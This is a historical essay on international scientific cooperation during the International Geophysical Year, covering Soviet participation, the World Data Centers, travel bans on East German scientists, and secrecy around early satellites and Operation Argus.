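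American scientists were not independent of their government either, since Berkner planned the Antarctic part of the IGY in close touch with a White House board. But he chose to do this, whereas a Soviet delegate could not leave the country without official permission. Soviet state control also helped the IGY, because once the Academy had the party's approval, it could promise ships and Arctic stations that no private society could have supplied.

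### Laclavère's letter to Moscow

Berkner tried to complete the map of Antarctic stations without the Soviet Academy, but he depended on Georges Laclavère, the IUGG's French general secretary, who thwarted the plan by sending Belousov the papers for the Paris meeting. Bulkeley, who interviewed Laclavère in 1990, recounts that a cryptic cable from Berkner reached Laclavère at his tea plantation in Assam in March 1955, but that he saw the full proposal only when he returned to Paris in April. Laclavère posted the invitations on 16 May for a meeting on 15 June. The Argentine and Chilean committees protested at the short notice, and the meeting was moved to 6 July. Berkner meanwhile repeated that only the nine nations on his list should come.

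Laclavère got around this condition without quite issuing an invitation. In his letter to Belousov, he mentioned in passing that Belgium had just announced an expedition, and he offered the Soviet committee as many copies of the minutes as it wanted. The "announcement" was only a conversation between the meteorologist Edmond Hoge and Nicolet, CSAGI's secretary-general. Hoge's committee later rebuked him for exceeding his authority.

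Belousov was in China, but his colleagues in Moscow understood the hint. On 29 June, Nesmeyanov wrote to Nicolet offering a Soviet station on either the Knox Coast or Princess Astrid Land, and did not mention Paris. A cable to Laclavère the same day said that Belousov would attend. The translation for the American committee turned the offer of one station into a plan for both, which made the offer sound less accommodating than it was.

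Visa difficulties kept Belousov away until the third day, and by then other countries had claimed both sites. Laurence Gould, who led the American delegation, already knew of Nesmeyanov's letter when he promised a station on the Knox Coast. Belousov asked for the South Pole, where the Americans had long planned a base. Bulkeley suspects that the Soviet side may have deliberately left this request out of the letter. Belousov was reluctant to give up the Knox Coast, which was ideally placed for measurements paired with those of Soviet Arctic stations.

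Bulkeley describes Laclavère as loyal to Western interests, but Berkner was asking him to hide a meeting from a member his union had just gained. A broker is useful to a government because the other side trusts him, so he will protect that trust even against the side he favours.

The Soviet Union would probably have sent ships to Antarctica without Laclavère's letter. Soviet newspapers had reported plans for an expedition since January, and the first ship sailed in November. But the letter brought Belousov to a meeting where he could negotiate over sites, which made a quarrel over one stretch of coast less likely.

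### Beijing's withdrawal

Belousov had gone to China partly on CSAGI's behalf. Chapman had always wanted the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing to take part in the IGY, and he hoped Soviet membership would help bring it in. In September 1955, two months after Belousov returned, Chapman announced that it was joining. Chinese scientists had some experience of such work from the Second Polar Year, when, the historians Wang and Zhang recount, they lacked the means for polar expeditions but were delighted to contribute measurements. The Harvard-trained meteorologist Zhu Kezhen coordinated most of that work. According to Wang, Zhu, by then a vice-president of the academy, also headed China's IGY committee.

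In 1957, CSAGI's officers accepted the academy in Taipei as well. The Beijing academy withdrew two days before the IGY opened. The Chinese side protested that the decision to accept Taipei was a mistake that served an American scheme to create "two Chinas", a matter on which "in no case can an ambiguity be permitted". The Wilson Center has published the protest in translation.

The dispute was about what it meant to be a national member. ICSU and its unions admitted scientific bodies, and IUPAP's statutes defined national members in terms of "territories that are scientifically independent". Under that rule, Taiwan and mainland China could each have a member. But the governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent all of China, so neither could accept a separate seat for the other. Lalli explains that membership could give a disputed territory semi-official recognition, whatever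 the scientists intended. The US State Department campaigned to get Taiwan into the unions, so it evidently thought membership mattered politically.

ICSU's 1958 resolution, which denied that membership implied recognition, did not settle the dispute over Chinese membership. IUPAP had accepted the physical society in Beijing that year, and in 1959 its executive committee, meeting in Moscow, voted to admit Taiwan's too. Beijing's society withdrew, although Edoardo Amaldi, IUPAP's Italian president, told its head that the union had been neutral, since it had also admitted East German physicists over West German objections. Beijing thought that treating the two Chinese societies alike favoured Taiwan. Mainland physicists joined only in the 1980s, after IUPAP had replaced "national" committees with "liaison" committees in its statutes. Astronomers found a similar solution by admitting two Chinese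 organisations, named after Nanjing and Taipei.

Recognition policy also prevented the American committee from hosting CSAGI's last assembly, because the Eisenhower administration did not recognise four of the countries that had IGY committees. The assembly met in Moscow in 1958 instead. Nobody came from Taiwan, and the participants argued bitterly in private about who was to blame.

### Visas for East German scientists

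Membership was of little use to scientists who could not travel, so ICSU also defended free circulation, the principle that genuine scientists should be able to attend international meetings whatever their nationality or politics. This principle was hardest to uphold for East Germans. The Western powers did not recognise East Germany, so its citizens needed temporary documents to travel west. These came from the Allied Travel Office in West Berlin, where the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had representatives. The office issued fewer and fewer of them after the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961.

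NATO became involved because of a dispute over an ice hockey team. According to the chapter on NATO in *Globalizing Physics*, a history of IUPAP, the United States kept East Germany's players out of the 1962 world championship in Colorado. When the hockey federation complained, American diplomats asked NATO to endorse the ban so that the United States would not face the criticism alone. NATO did so in January 1962, and the ban then applied in all its member states. That July, no East German physicist could attend an IUPAP-sponsored semiconductor conference in Exeter.

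Bhabha, IUPAP's president, wrote to NATO's science adviser, the American physicist William Allis, who never replied. The letter has since disappeared. Pierre Fleury, IUPAP's secretary general, had once helped NATO choose research projects, and he managed to arrange a meeting in April 1963. He described the case as one about physicists in the Soviet zone of Germany, to avoid calling East Germany a state, but he won no concession. ICSU's president, the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius, and his executive secretary decided instead to ask the academies of the four governments behind the travel office to lobby at home against the restrictions.

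In spring 1963, the four powers offered a compromise that the US National Academy of Sciences had worked on. East Germans could travel if they joined an "all-German" delegation with West Germans. Some went to a geophysics congress in Berkeley that August on those terms. But the East German academy discouraged its members from accepting the compromise, and the authorities refused exit permits to nine scientists bound for a crystallography congress. Eastern European governments had also begun to deny visas to West German physicists.

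In November, ICSU's general assembly resolved in Vienna to "take all measures within its powers" to ensure that scientists could attend meetings. ICSU also set up a standing committee on free circulation. By then, diplomats had begun to dismantle the ban. The Danish ambassador complained to NATO's council that Gustav Hertz, a world-renowned East German physicist, had been unable to go to Copenhagen to give Niels Bohr's wife a medal. On 6 November, the West German ambassador proposed dropping the all-German condition if East Germans abroad avoided political activity, including flying their flag. In 1964, East German scientists and athletes received more than 300 travel documents, although France and Italy still refused many applicants.

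*Globalizing Physics* credits IUPAP's officers with drawing attention to the ban but not with ending it. Scientists' protests may have had more effect through Denmark, whose ambassador cited the anger of Danish scientists in making his case.

### Sponsorship as a sanction

The strongest penalty in ICSU's rules on free circulation was to remove its name from a meeting. In 1974, its general assembly recommended a procedure that the chemists' union had recently adopted (International Council of Scientific Unions, 1974). Scientists were to apply for visas at least three months before a meeting. If the host country had not granted the visas or promised them in writing a month before the meeting, the union should withdraw its sponsorship and suspend plans for other meetings there. The penalty fell first on the scientists organising the meeting, who had no power to issue visas. The standing committee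 otherwise worked quietly, by writing to influential people in the countries concerned. Kaiser judges that it broadly succeeded as a watchdog.

Leading a scientific union did not give a scientist power over his own government. In 1968, while Blokhintsev was president of IUPAP, the Israeli physicist Amos de-Shalit could not get a Soviet visa for a union meeting at Dubna because Moscow had broken off relations with Israel. Blokhintsev tried to help but failed. That August, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia. When a member of IUPAP's executive committee proposed a resolution on the effects of political activity on science, Blokhintsev replied that the union traditionally avoided purely political subjects, and the member withdrew the proposal the next day. The union's neutrality had allowed Soviet physicists to join, but it also made the union reluctant to comment on their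 government's actions.

ICSU could bring rivals together, and its joint commissions could help them agree on measurement standards. But it could not require members to take part or deliver what they had promised. It had no inspectors, and its later statutes committed it to respect "the independence of the internal science policies" of its national members. Even in the early 2000s, its secretariat had only twelve people.

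ICSU's successor, the International Science Council, has around 250 member organisations and also relies on persuasion. In *International scientific collaboration* (2025), its governing board warned that cooperation built over many decades had become "vulnerable and fragile". It argued that collaboration had often survived geopolitical tension because every nation had an interest in protecting the global commons. The board also objected to the spread of the policy phrase that science should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", and asked governments not to restrict research beyond "legitimate need". It did not define that need, name any government or propose a penalty.

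## The World Data Centers and the rules for exchanging data

Through ICSU, scientists could agree to measure the same things at the same time, but their governments still had to let the results leave the country. Because of early Cold War secrecy, the two blocs exchanged some weather data and little else about the Earth. In the Soviet Union, even earthquake records were top secret, partly because they could reveal nuclear tests. In the *Distillations* magazine article *Information Overload*, the historian Elena Aronova says the authorities banned Soviet scientists from using the word "earthquake" in public.

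The IGY depended on exchanging records of this kind. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where Aronova studied the episode, lists thirteen IGY disciplines, from glaciology to cosmic rays, and says all of them had direct military implications.

### Basic data and final products

In Aronova's reconstruction, the planners solved this by dividing information into two kinds. "Basic data" were the elementary units, which the planners said had no value without context, so a government could safely give them to an enemy. "Final products", such as reports, could stay classified. By this test, one observatory's reading of the magnetic field would be basic data, and a study that used many such readings to predict radio blackouts over the Arctic would be a final product.

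The distinction suited the way the IGY divided its work. Bulkeley points out that the programme covered only the collection and exchange of measurements. Scientists drew their conclusions later, in their own institutions.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a measurement has no value without context, because the other side may already have the context. A single gravity reading from a remote coast means nothing to most people, but it is useful to a missile designer whose map of the Earth's gravity has a gap there. The data centres also supplied context, since they existed to bring records together. One station's seismogram shows that the ground shook, but the records of several stations together show where the shock began. Aronova calls the theory of knowledge behind the distinction thin and "atomistic".

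Soviet officials did not rely on the distinction either. Bulkeley found the minutes of a meeting in Moscow on 10 March 1958, where eighteen men from powerful Soviet organisations met as the IGY committee's working group on oceanography. The group wanted the Soviet centre to hold all the country's ocean data, but wanted to keep from foreigners the "internal observations" that scientists were making under the current Five-Year Plan. It decided to keep both collections at the centre but handle them separately, so that only data officially assigned to the IGY went abroad. The internal observations were measurements too, so the group would have had little reason to hold them back if it had thought measurements harmless.

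The distinction probably succeeded because both governments already wanted the exchange, and the idea of basic data gave officials a respectable reason to approve it. Neither could take readings on the other's territory, and Korsmo notes that both needed geophysical data from far beyond their own borders. In Aronova's account, the military used the IGY to obtain needed data, while scientists used it to renegotiate the line between open and classified research.

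### Who kept the records

At one of CSAGI's first organisational meetings, in 1955, the American and Soviet representatives competed to host the complete set of IGY records, according to *Big Science and Big Data in Biology* (Aronova, Baker and Oreskes, 2010). CSAGI invited the participating academies to set up centres at their own expense. The American and Soviet academies each offered to cover every discipline, and their centres became World Data Centers A and B. Academies in other countries took on single disciplines as centre C, which had branches in Western Europe (C1) and in Asia and Australasia (C2). Each centre was to copy the data it received for the others.

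The World Data Center for Geomagnetism, Kyoto, one of the Asian branches, says that keeping duplicate data at separate centres protected the data from a catastrophe at any one centre and made it easier for scientists to send and obtain. The organisers had a recent example of such a loss. James (2025), in *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)*, recounts that much of the data from the Second Polar Year had a single holder, on one side or the other, when the Second World War began. The war cut off access to the data, and stacks of records disappeared. Duplication also meant that neither superpower had to rely on the other to preserve the records or release them in a crisis.

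The number of copies varied by discipline. Four centres held data on the ionosphere and geomagnetism, but only A and B held data on the oceans. Centre A was a network of eleven American institutions. Centre B had two sections, one at the Soviet Academy's Institute for Aeroclimatology, which handled eight disciplines, and one at NIZMIR, which handled five. Aronova and colleagues write that all the centres were working when the IGY began, but Bulkeley cites a Soviet report from late 1957 that lists centre B among the parts of the programme that were not ready, and the centre opened in 1958.

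IGY data were to be available to all scientists. Bulkeley credits this rule to Belousov's intervention at the Brussels assembly of 1955, though his source is an unsigned intelligence report. ICSU, which later became the International Council for Science, kept the rule for decades. Under its *Using the WDC System*, all centres are open to visitors during normal working hours, and scientists who write for data pay only for copying and sending. That text dates from the 1990s, but ICSU's *Principles and Responsibilities of ICSU World Data Centers* describes the basic principles as "essentially unchanged" since the IGY. An American who wanted to read records in Moscow still needed a Soviet visa, so the right to order copies may have mattered more than the right to visit.

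### From ship to punched card

In each discipline, a working group of specialists decided what scientists should send to the centres, in what form and by what date. CSAGI published these instructions from 1957 as Guides to Data Exchange, which formally defined what counted as open data. According to the International Council for Science's *Introduction* to the system, the planners recommended in 1955 that the centres prepare for machine-readable data, which then meant punched cards and punched tape.

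The form of the data differed by subject. Ionospheric stations sent copies of their original films, as did the operators of cameras that photographed the whole sky for auroras. Weather and cosmic-ray observers sent tables of figures. Scientists exchanged few raw data in glaciology or in rocket and satellite research, where the two sides never settled all their rules. Scientists in these fields mostly supplied reports and publications, which the planners had called final products.

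Aronova and colleagues describe what happened to one kind of data, plankton measurements from research cruises. Scientists sampled the plankton at points along a ship's route. The Guide called on them to send the oceanography section of centre A the quantity and composition of the plankton layers in a standard format, with a chart of the sampling points. The section could then have the figures punched onto cards, run through an IBM 709 computer at Texas A&M College and displayed in a form researchers could use.

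The ships had not all measured the same thing. Some scientists used radioactive carbon, some analysed pigments, and others estimated the total mass of plankton. In 1961 Luis Capurro, the section's associate director, and Maxwell Doty, a botanist at the University of Hawaii, tried to assemble all the plankton data that the section had received. To produce a coherent publication, they had to restrict it to the radiocarbon and pigment results and leave out vast amounts of data. Plankton was a harder case than most, because the planners had designed the centres for geophysics and included biological observations only provisionally. But it shows that a common reporting format is of limited use without a common method of obtaining the results.

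### Keeping accounts

The planners expected data to flow to the centres once governments had opened them. A coordinator in Brussels tracked what the stations sent and arranged for copies to go between centres. The flow began slowly, but by the end of 1959 it was good enough to show that the system worked.

According to Aronova, keeping the data moving took constant negotiation and supervision. The centres on both sides counted the "pieces of data" they received and exchanged, and data became a kind of currency between the two main holders. The imbalance in this trade helped to sustain it. The geophysicists who ran centre B regularly told their patrons that the Soviet Union received more than it gave. This was a good argument for people who needed money from a government that distrusted foreign contacts, because it presented the exchange as a net gain for the country.

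The argument also gives some reason to doubt the claim, and Bulkeley's evidence shows that centre B received less than its staff had hoped. National committees had to send their data to a centre, but sending a set to Moscow as well as to the West was optional, and few committees outside the Eastern bloc did so. Scientists did not have to send the centres the papers they later wrote, and fewer arrived than the Soviet side expected. According to a report on centre B's work from 1957 to 1975, in many categories fewer than half of the IGY committees had sent data for 1957–59. The Soviet Union may still have received more than it sent, since it was one country exchanging data with dozens.

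In May 1959, on behalf of the American IGY committee, P. Hart surveyed the data that centre A had received from the Soviet Union. He judged the flow "considerable" and, for several disciplines, above the world average. He found the Soviet data on auroras and glaciers "weak" and those on rockets and satellites still unsatisfactory. In 1960 centre B issued a tally of everything it had sent and received. The tally listed no rocket or satellite data in either direction, although centre B was responsible for both subjects.

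These accounts let each government check that the other was taking part, without inspectors or a treaty. A tally could show that a country had stopped sending ionospheric films, but not whether the films were any good or which observations the country had never assigned to the IGY.

### Records that nobody used

Alan Shapley, vice-chairman of the American IGY committee, called the programme a "big data collecting binge" in 1960. Scientists had accumulated thousands of miles of microfilm, millions of data sheets and hundreds of thousands of photographs. Planners at one meteorological centre considered putting their records on a computer until they worked out that they would need 50 million punched cards. Aronova, in *Doing Things with Data* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science), writes that the World Data Centers became gigantic copy centres.

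Aronova told Distillations that researchers used or even processed only a small part of this collection. Its size, which the American committee complained about in 1960, was one cause, and its variety was another. The aurora records alone included photographs, maps, observers' logs, tables and documentary films, and nobody had a quick way to compare them. American geophysicists tried to convert such records into a form that computers could read. Their Soviet colleagues were equally interested in microfilm machines that could search and sort records without converting them, and East Germany supplied models for them to copy and adapt. Computers soon overtook microfilm, and the film can begin to decay after several decades.

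There were important exceptions, such as Charles David Keeling's record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which had its roots in IGY research. Aronova's finding also bears on the dispute over basic data. The planners had argued that raw measurements were of little use to an enemy until someone turned them into something else. Most of the IGY's measurements did turn out to be of little use to anyone, because of their volume and incompatible formats. This doesn't prove that the exchange was harmless, because a military analyst who wanted readings from a few stations near a missile range or test site would not have needed to process the whole archive.

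### What became of the centres

CSAGI had planned the centres for the IGY, but in 1960 ICSU's geophysical committee invited scientists to keep sending similar data, and most of the centres agreed to accept them. ICSU revised the Guides four times between 1963 and 1987 and set up a panel in 1968 to coordinate the system. China, which had withdrawn from the IGY, established its own set of centres, known as D, in 1988.

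By then ICSU had largely given up the principle of complete duplicate sets. The International Council for Science's *The Modern WDC System* explains that spacecraft produced too much data for the centres to copy within their budgets. Many scientists who had built the instruments also had the right to use the results first. A centre might therefore hold only a description of a data set and refer users to the laboratory that kept it. This was practical, but it made access depend once again on the data's owner. The same text warns the centres to guard against attempts by "national or commercial interests" to restrict the flow of data, and adds that records from ordinary monitoring stations were also becoming harder to obtain.

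In 2008, *A 21st-century vision for geophysical data management* (Baker) counted 52 World Data Centers in 12 countries. That year ICSU's members agreed to replace the ageing system with the World Data System, and the transition was under way in 2010. The World Data System is now a body of the International Science Council. Its members are separate data organisations, including the American agency NCEI, which still runs World Data Centers for geophysics, meteorology, oceanography and past climates.

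## Satellites, rockets and military secrecy, 1954–1959

Rockets and satellites were the part of the IGY where the data-sharing rules broke down. Satellites entered the programme in Rome in 1954, when Berkner persuaded the American delegation to propose them and CSAGI invited countries to try launching one. The Soviet delegates had missed the working groups and came to the closing session on 4 October with no instructions about satellites. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes them as silent witnesses to the vote. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 exactly three years later, on 4 October 1957.

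CSAGI had otherwise asked for stations, ships and instruments, which an academy could supply or borrow. Launching a satellite required a rocket about as powerful as a long-range missile, and the armed forces controlled such rockets. Each government therefore had to decide whether to lend military technology to a scientific programme and how much of it to reveal.

### NSC 5520 and the right to fly over other countries

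The American IGY committee spent several months studying whether a satellite was feasible, and its proposal reached the government in the spring of 1955. By then Eisenhower's advisers had their own reason to want one. Eisenhower had asked a panel led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how to protect the country from a surprise nuclear attack. The panel wanted much better intelligence about Soviet forces, but sending aircraft into another country's airspace without permission violated international law. According to *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992), the panel suggested flying a small scientific satellite above national airspace to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without its consent. Reconnaissance satellites could then follow.

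The National Security Council, which advised the president on foreign and military policy, considered the idea in NSC 5520, a draft dated 20 May 1955. The council endorsed the policy on 26 May, and Eisenhower approved it the next day. The text of NSC 5520 accompanies *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), a memorandum that the council sent to people who held copies of the policy a week after Sputnik.

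According to NSC 5520, the Defense Department could probably orbit a satellite weighing 5 to 10 pounds in 1957 or 1958, for about $20 million. NSC 5520 recommended trying to launch it under international auspices, such as the IGY, to emphasise its peaceful purposes. But the arrangement had to leave the United States free to run its other satellite programmes, cause no delay, and protect secrets such as the means of launching. It also could not imply that any nation beneath the orbit had to give prior consent. The work could not seriously delay other major defence projects. The satellite and much information about its orbit would be public.

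Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, wrote in an attached letter that the IGY was useful because the project needed sponsors who were hard to criticise. He wrote that the launch might frighten people and that the Soviet Union would try to discredit it. He added that the United States could answer any Communist campaign against the satellite by pointing out that the Soviet Union belonged to the body that had endorsed it. The Soviet delegates had stayed silent in Rome, which was now useful to Washington.

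The White House announced the satellite project on 29 July 1955. NASA's *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955* notes that the announcement presented the satellite as a contribution to the IGY whose data would benefit scientists of all nations. Hall reports that officials had agreed two days earlier not to connect the project in any way with missile development.

### How much overflight mattered

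Hall calls the IGY satellite a "stalking horse" for later military satellites. The historian Walter McDougall first made this argument in 1985, using declassified council papers. He also suggested that the government chose the satellite's launch rocket for its civilian appearance, and that it knowingly risked letting the Soviet Union launch first, since a Soviet satellite would establish the same right of passage.

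Few historians have accepted that the United States was willing to come second, because there is little positive evidence for it. The argument that it chose its rocket to look civilian lasted longer. In 1955 an advisory committee preferred Vanguard, which the Naval Research Laboratory would develop from research rockets, to an Army proposal that used the Redstone missile. But minutes declassified decades later show that on 16 August 1955 Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for research, argued for putting the Navy's satellite on an Army rocket. Quarles was a leading advocate of the overflight policy, so he would hardly have done this if he had thought the policy needed a civilian-looking rocket.

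NSC 5520 shows that overflight mattered, but not that it mattered most. Among the benefits of a satellite, it first lists scientific findings about air drag, the Earth's shape and gravity, and the ionosphere, which would also help missile research. Later it says that the first nation to launch would gain prestige, and then it discusses testing "freedom of space". Its technical annex considered a launch from Florida into an orbit that would reach no farther north than 35 degrees, just south of the Soviet border. A satellite in that orbit would have tested the principle over many countries, but not over the Soviet Union, which American planners most wanted to photograph. However, censors deleted several passages from this declassified copy, and NASA's note says the document also recommended developing reconnaissance satellites, so the missing text may have made the link to reconnaissance more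 explicit.

Sputnik soon passed over most of the inhabited world, including the United States. By 1959, Hall notes, a United Nations committee had accepted that peaceful space vehicles could fly over any territory.

### The R-7 comes first

In the Soviet Union, it was mainly rocket engineers who pushed for a satellite. Sergei Korolev was designing the R-7, the country's first intercontinental ballistic missile. In May 1954, six days after the government assigned him the project, he sent officials a report by his colleague Mikhail Tikhonravov on launching a satellite. The government allowed only a modest study.

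The White House announcement helped Korolev's case. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired an Academy commission on space flight, told reporters in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite would be possible within two years. On 30 August 1955, Korolev met officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which managed the defence industry. Alexander Mrykin, the colonel who oversaw missile procurement, told him they would consider a satellite only after the R-7 finished its flight tests. But the commission's chairman, Vasily Ryabikov, seems to have approved a small programme. Later that day Korolev told scientists at the Academy that he hoped to begin launches between April and July 1957, before the IGY opened. A government decree authorised the project on 30 January 1956.

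Korsmo writes that Khrushchev agreed to the satellite only after receiving assurances that it would not take attention or resources from the R-7. When he agreed is less clear. In Air & Space Magazine's *We Shocked the World*, his son Sergei recalls accompanying him to Korolev's design office on 26 February 1956, where they heard a short talk on using the R-7 to launch a satellite. This visit came four weeks after the decree. Siddiqi thinks the government regarded the satellite as another inexpensive scientific rocket flight, of the kind political leaders usually ignored. If so, Khrushchev may have been protecting the missile from a project that others had already approved.

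The original design was for a laboratory weighing 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms. By the end of 1956 it was far behind schedule, and ground tests had shown that the R-7's engines could not lift it. In January 1957 Korolev proposed launching two simple satellites first, between April and June. The R-7 then failed in its first three flights and did not succeed until 21 August. Korolev had meant to launch before the IGY began, but the missile's delays meant that Sputnik was launched during it.

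The Soviet IGY committee had little part in this work. Bulkeley found that it showed no sign of wanting a role in the satellite programme until the end of 1956, when it added the rocket scientist Anatoly Blagonravov as a member. Its working group on rockets and satellites had no convener until three months after Sputnik's launch, and there is no trace of any work by the group. The Soviet scientists whom the Americans met at CSAGI could therefore promise very little, and some may have known little.

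### From Brussels to Washington

The Soviet Union sent two observers, N. Pinus and his interpreter, Zabrodin, to the working group on rockets and satellites at CSAGI's Brussels assembly in September 1955. Neither made any comment. Peter Wyckoff, an American air force scientist, reported that Pinus seemed to speak no English in the meeting but replied in perfect English when Wyckoff greeted him at a Soviet embassy reception. Wyckoff thought it inconceivable that the Soviet Union had no satellite programme. He was right that work was under way, but there was little to hide, because Korolev had won Ryabikov's approval less than two weeks earlier.

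Berkner organised a symposium on satellites for the Barcelona assembly in September 1956, partly to get the Soviet side to talk. In August the Soviet committee had requested visas for two upper-atmosphere physicists, Sergei Poloskov and Boris Mirtov, who was a member of Korolev's team, but neither came. Bardin announced that a satellite project existed and, by eyewitness accounts, said nothing more about it. Three months later Poloskov caused a sensation in Paris with a paper on Soviet research rockets. Bulkeley does not know why the Soviet authorities preferred Paris, but says another part of the state may have overruled the committee.

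When the Soviet committee proposed a special IGY conference on rockets and satellites in early 1957, the Americans refused until they had written information. Belousov brought an outline to a CSAGI meeting in Brussels that June. Richard Porter, who chaired the American IGY panel on satellites, found it so vague that he wrote on his copy, "They have not said:– and we have", followed by twelve points, including launch sites, tracking systems and instruments. The outline was still enough for the Americans to agree to host the conference.

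The conference opened in Washington on 30 September. Blagonravov led a small delegation, which he said Moscow had cut at the last moment. The programme worried Korolev, who was at the Soviet launch area, because it listed an American paper for 6 October called "Satellite Over the Planet". He suspected that the Americans had timed the paper to accompany a secret launch. KGB officers assured him that this was not so, but he moved his own launch forward from 6 to 4 October. The conference was ending when Sputnik 1 went into orbit. In his closing remarks, Chapman named the Soviet Union the first winner of "this grand cooperative race", and observed that one side had reported its plans and setbacks while the other had worked in silence.

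### Two frequencies and a lost letter

American scientists had trouble tracking Sputnik because it transmitted on frequencies they had not prepared for. The annex to NSC 5520 had explained that radio tracking was necessary because a satellite would be visible only when the sky was dark and sunlight still reached it, for about 50 minutes at dawn and 50 at dusk. Radio stations could follow it at any hour if they could receive its signal.

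The American stations received signals at 108 megahertz, where a radio wave is about 2.8 metres long. They found a satellite's direction by comparing the arrival of its waves at pairs of antennas a known distance apart, which required antennas, spacing and receivers designed for the wavelength. Sputnik transmitted at 20.005 and 40.002 megahertz, on waves of about 15 and 7.5 metres, so the American network could not track it without additional equipment.

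The Soviet choice of frequency had a scientific advantage. The ionosphere bends radio waves by an amount that falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so it bends a 20-megahertz signal nearly 30 times as much as one at 108. This makes the lower frequency worse for locating a satellite but better for studying the ionosphere, especially when scientists can compare two signals. British scientists saw the potential for experiments in August 1957, though they worried about the mismatch. Ordinary shortwave sets could also receive 20 megahertz, and Soviet amateur radio clubs trained members at about 25 places to listen.

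Historians differ on whether the Soviet Union had broken an agreement. Korsmo writes that the working group at Barcelona agreed that both countries would use compatible tracking equipment. According to Bulkeley, the Americans proposed their own frequency for all IGY satellites, and a small Soviet delegation with limited English was in no position to comment or disagree. Perhaps the Soviet delegates did not object because they could not follow the discussion or had no authority to answer.

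The Soviet Union had disclosed its frequencies before the launch, in a letter from Bardin to Berkner on 16 August 1957. The letter reached Washington, but nobody circulated it to the satellite panel, for reasons Bulkeley could not discover. British scientists tried and failed to alert their American colleagues. From June to August, the magazine *Radio* had also published details of the planned signals and the equipment for receiving them, but Western observers of the Soviet Union missed them. Delegates in Washington were nevertheless annoyed when their Soviet guests mentioned the frequencies. The IGY's manual on rockets and satellites later collected all the Soviet information that had arrived before Sputnik, except Bardin's letter.

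Bardin gave seven weeks' notice, which left little time to re-equip a worldwide network. But the Soviets had been more open on this point than the Americans realised, and careless handling in Washington made them look more secretive than they were.

### The quarrel over raw recordings

Satellites also raised a problem that ground stations did not, because much of a satellite's record ended up on tapes in other countries. Most early satellites sent their measurements by radio as they made them, so a station could collect only what they transmitted while above its horizon. The tapes held abroad were most useful to the country that had built the satellite, because it knew which instrument produced each signal and how to convert the signal into a measurement.

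The two sides could not agree whether a country that recorded signals from a foreign satellite had to send the original, unprocessed recordings to the owner's IGY committee, or how soon. The Soviet Union had more to gain from such a rule because it had few friendly stations outside its own territory and especially lacked recordings from the Southern Hemisphere.

Archibald Day, CSAGI's British coordinator, went to Moscow in January 1958 to settle the outstanding rules. The Soviet Union had launched two satellites by then. Its committee gave Day its own revisions, discussed them with him, and later sent a version to which it said "we shall stick". Day accepted what he called "the two programme principle", an agreement to differ, but in April he was still asking for amendments as he finished his guide to the World Data Centers. A working group at the Moscow assembly that summer tried to resolve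 the differences, but its American chairman, Homer Newell, reported that it had not reached complete agreement. The rules published in 1959 recorded the disagreement. CSAGI could not compel either country to give up its recordings, but printing the differences at least allowed it to publish the rules.

The dispute also affected who received credit for the IGY's best-known discovery in space. Sputnik 2, launched in November 1957, carried counters for charged particles, but it reached its highest altitude over the Southern Hemisphere, out of range of Soviet stations. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, went up on an Army rocket on 31 January 1958, carrying a counter from James Van Allen's laboratory in Iowa. That May, Van Allen announced that intense radiation, trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, surrounded the planet. The regions of radiation later became known as the Van Allen belts.

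In 1959 Van Allen considered whether his group had come first because the Americans could collect more data from foreign stations. His "carefully stated opinion", as Bulkeley calls it, was that this was not the reason. He was defending his own priority, but he had a good technical argument. Explorer 3, launched in March 1958, carried a tape recorder that stored measurements from a whole orbit and played them back over a ground station, which made his group less dependent on stations around the world.

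### Operation Argus

The United States later concealed measurements from one of its own IGY satellites. In late 1957 and early 1958, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted that a nuclear explosion at extremely high altitude would create an artificial radiation belt. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Operation Argus*, the Argus tests were meant to check his theory, because such a belt might interfere with communications and weapons.

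The government approved the experiment in April 1958 and hurried it because a halt to atmospheric nuclear testing seemed likely that autumn. The Black Vault's *Operation Argus* describes a naval force of nine ships and about 4,500 people. The USS *Norton Sound* launched the three bombs over the South Atlantic on 27 August, 30 August and 6 September. Press reports later put the explosions about 300 miles above the Earth. Explorer IV, a satellite with radiation counters, was to measure the natural background radiation first and then the effects of the bombs. The first explosion came less than a month after American and Soviet scientists argued over satellite data at CSAGI's assembly in Moscow.

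In a letter to Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, The New York Times (1959) explained that it had learned of Argus before the tests. It had consulted Porter, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had then urgently asked it not to publish. Porter, who had counted twelve Soviet omissions in 1957, now also knew of a large American omission.

Argus became harder to keep secret as scientists discussed Explorer IV's results. In December 1958 Van Allen reported publicly that the satellite had detected a threefold rise in radiation associated with other American nuclear explosions, above Johnston Island in the Pacific, and science writers began asking questions. In February 1959 Van Allen sent Killian a secret memorandum on declassifying Argus. When the newspaper told officials it was about to publish, the Defense Department decided to declassify as much as it could, according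 to *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)* (2012). The story appeared on 19 March 1959. TIME's *Argus-Eyed Russians* reports that the "breach of security" disturbed officials.

Quarles, an early sponsor of the IGY satellite, confirmed the tests for the Pentagon. The Harvard Crimson's *Misguided Secrecy* was less concerned about the bombs than about Explorer IV. It noted that IGY rules required the release of all information by September 1959, and accused the government of losing its qualms about hiding the satellite's data. The United States had not yet broken that rule, since the deadline was still six months away when the story came out. But its officials had acted to protect a military secret, and the disclosure came from a newspaper's decision to publish, not from the IGY timetable.

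### What each side shared and withheld

Soviet secrecy covered people as well as machines. After Sputnik, the press called Korolev only the "Chief Designer of Rocket-Space Systems", and he wrote in *Pravda* as "Professor K. Sergeyev". Soviet encyclopedias placed him in an unnamed "machine building" institute. Foreign scientists instead met Sedov, whose commission had little influence on the programme, in Siddiqi's judgement. The Soviet Union and the United States both kept the details of their military rockets secret, but they differed in what they revealed about satellites and when.

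| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
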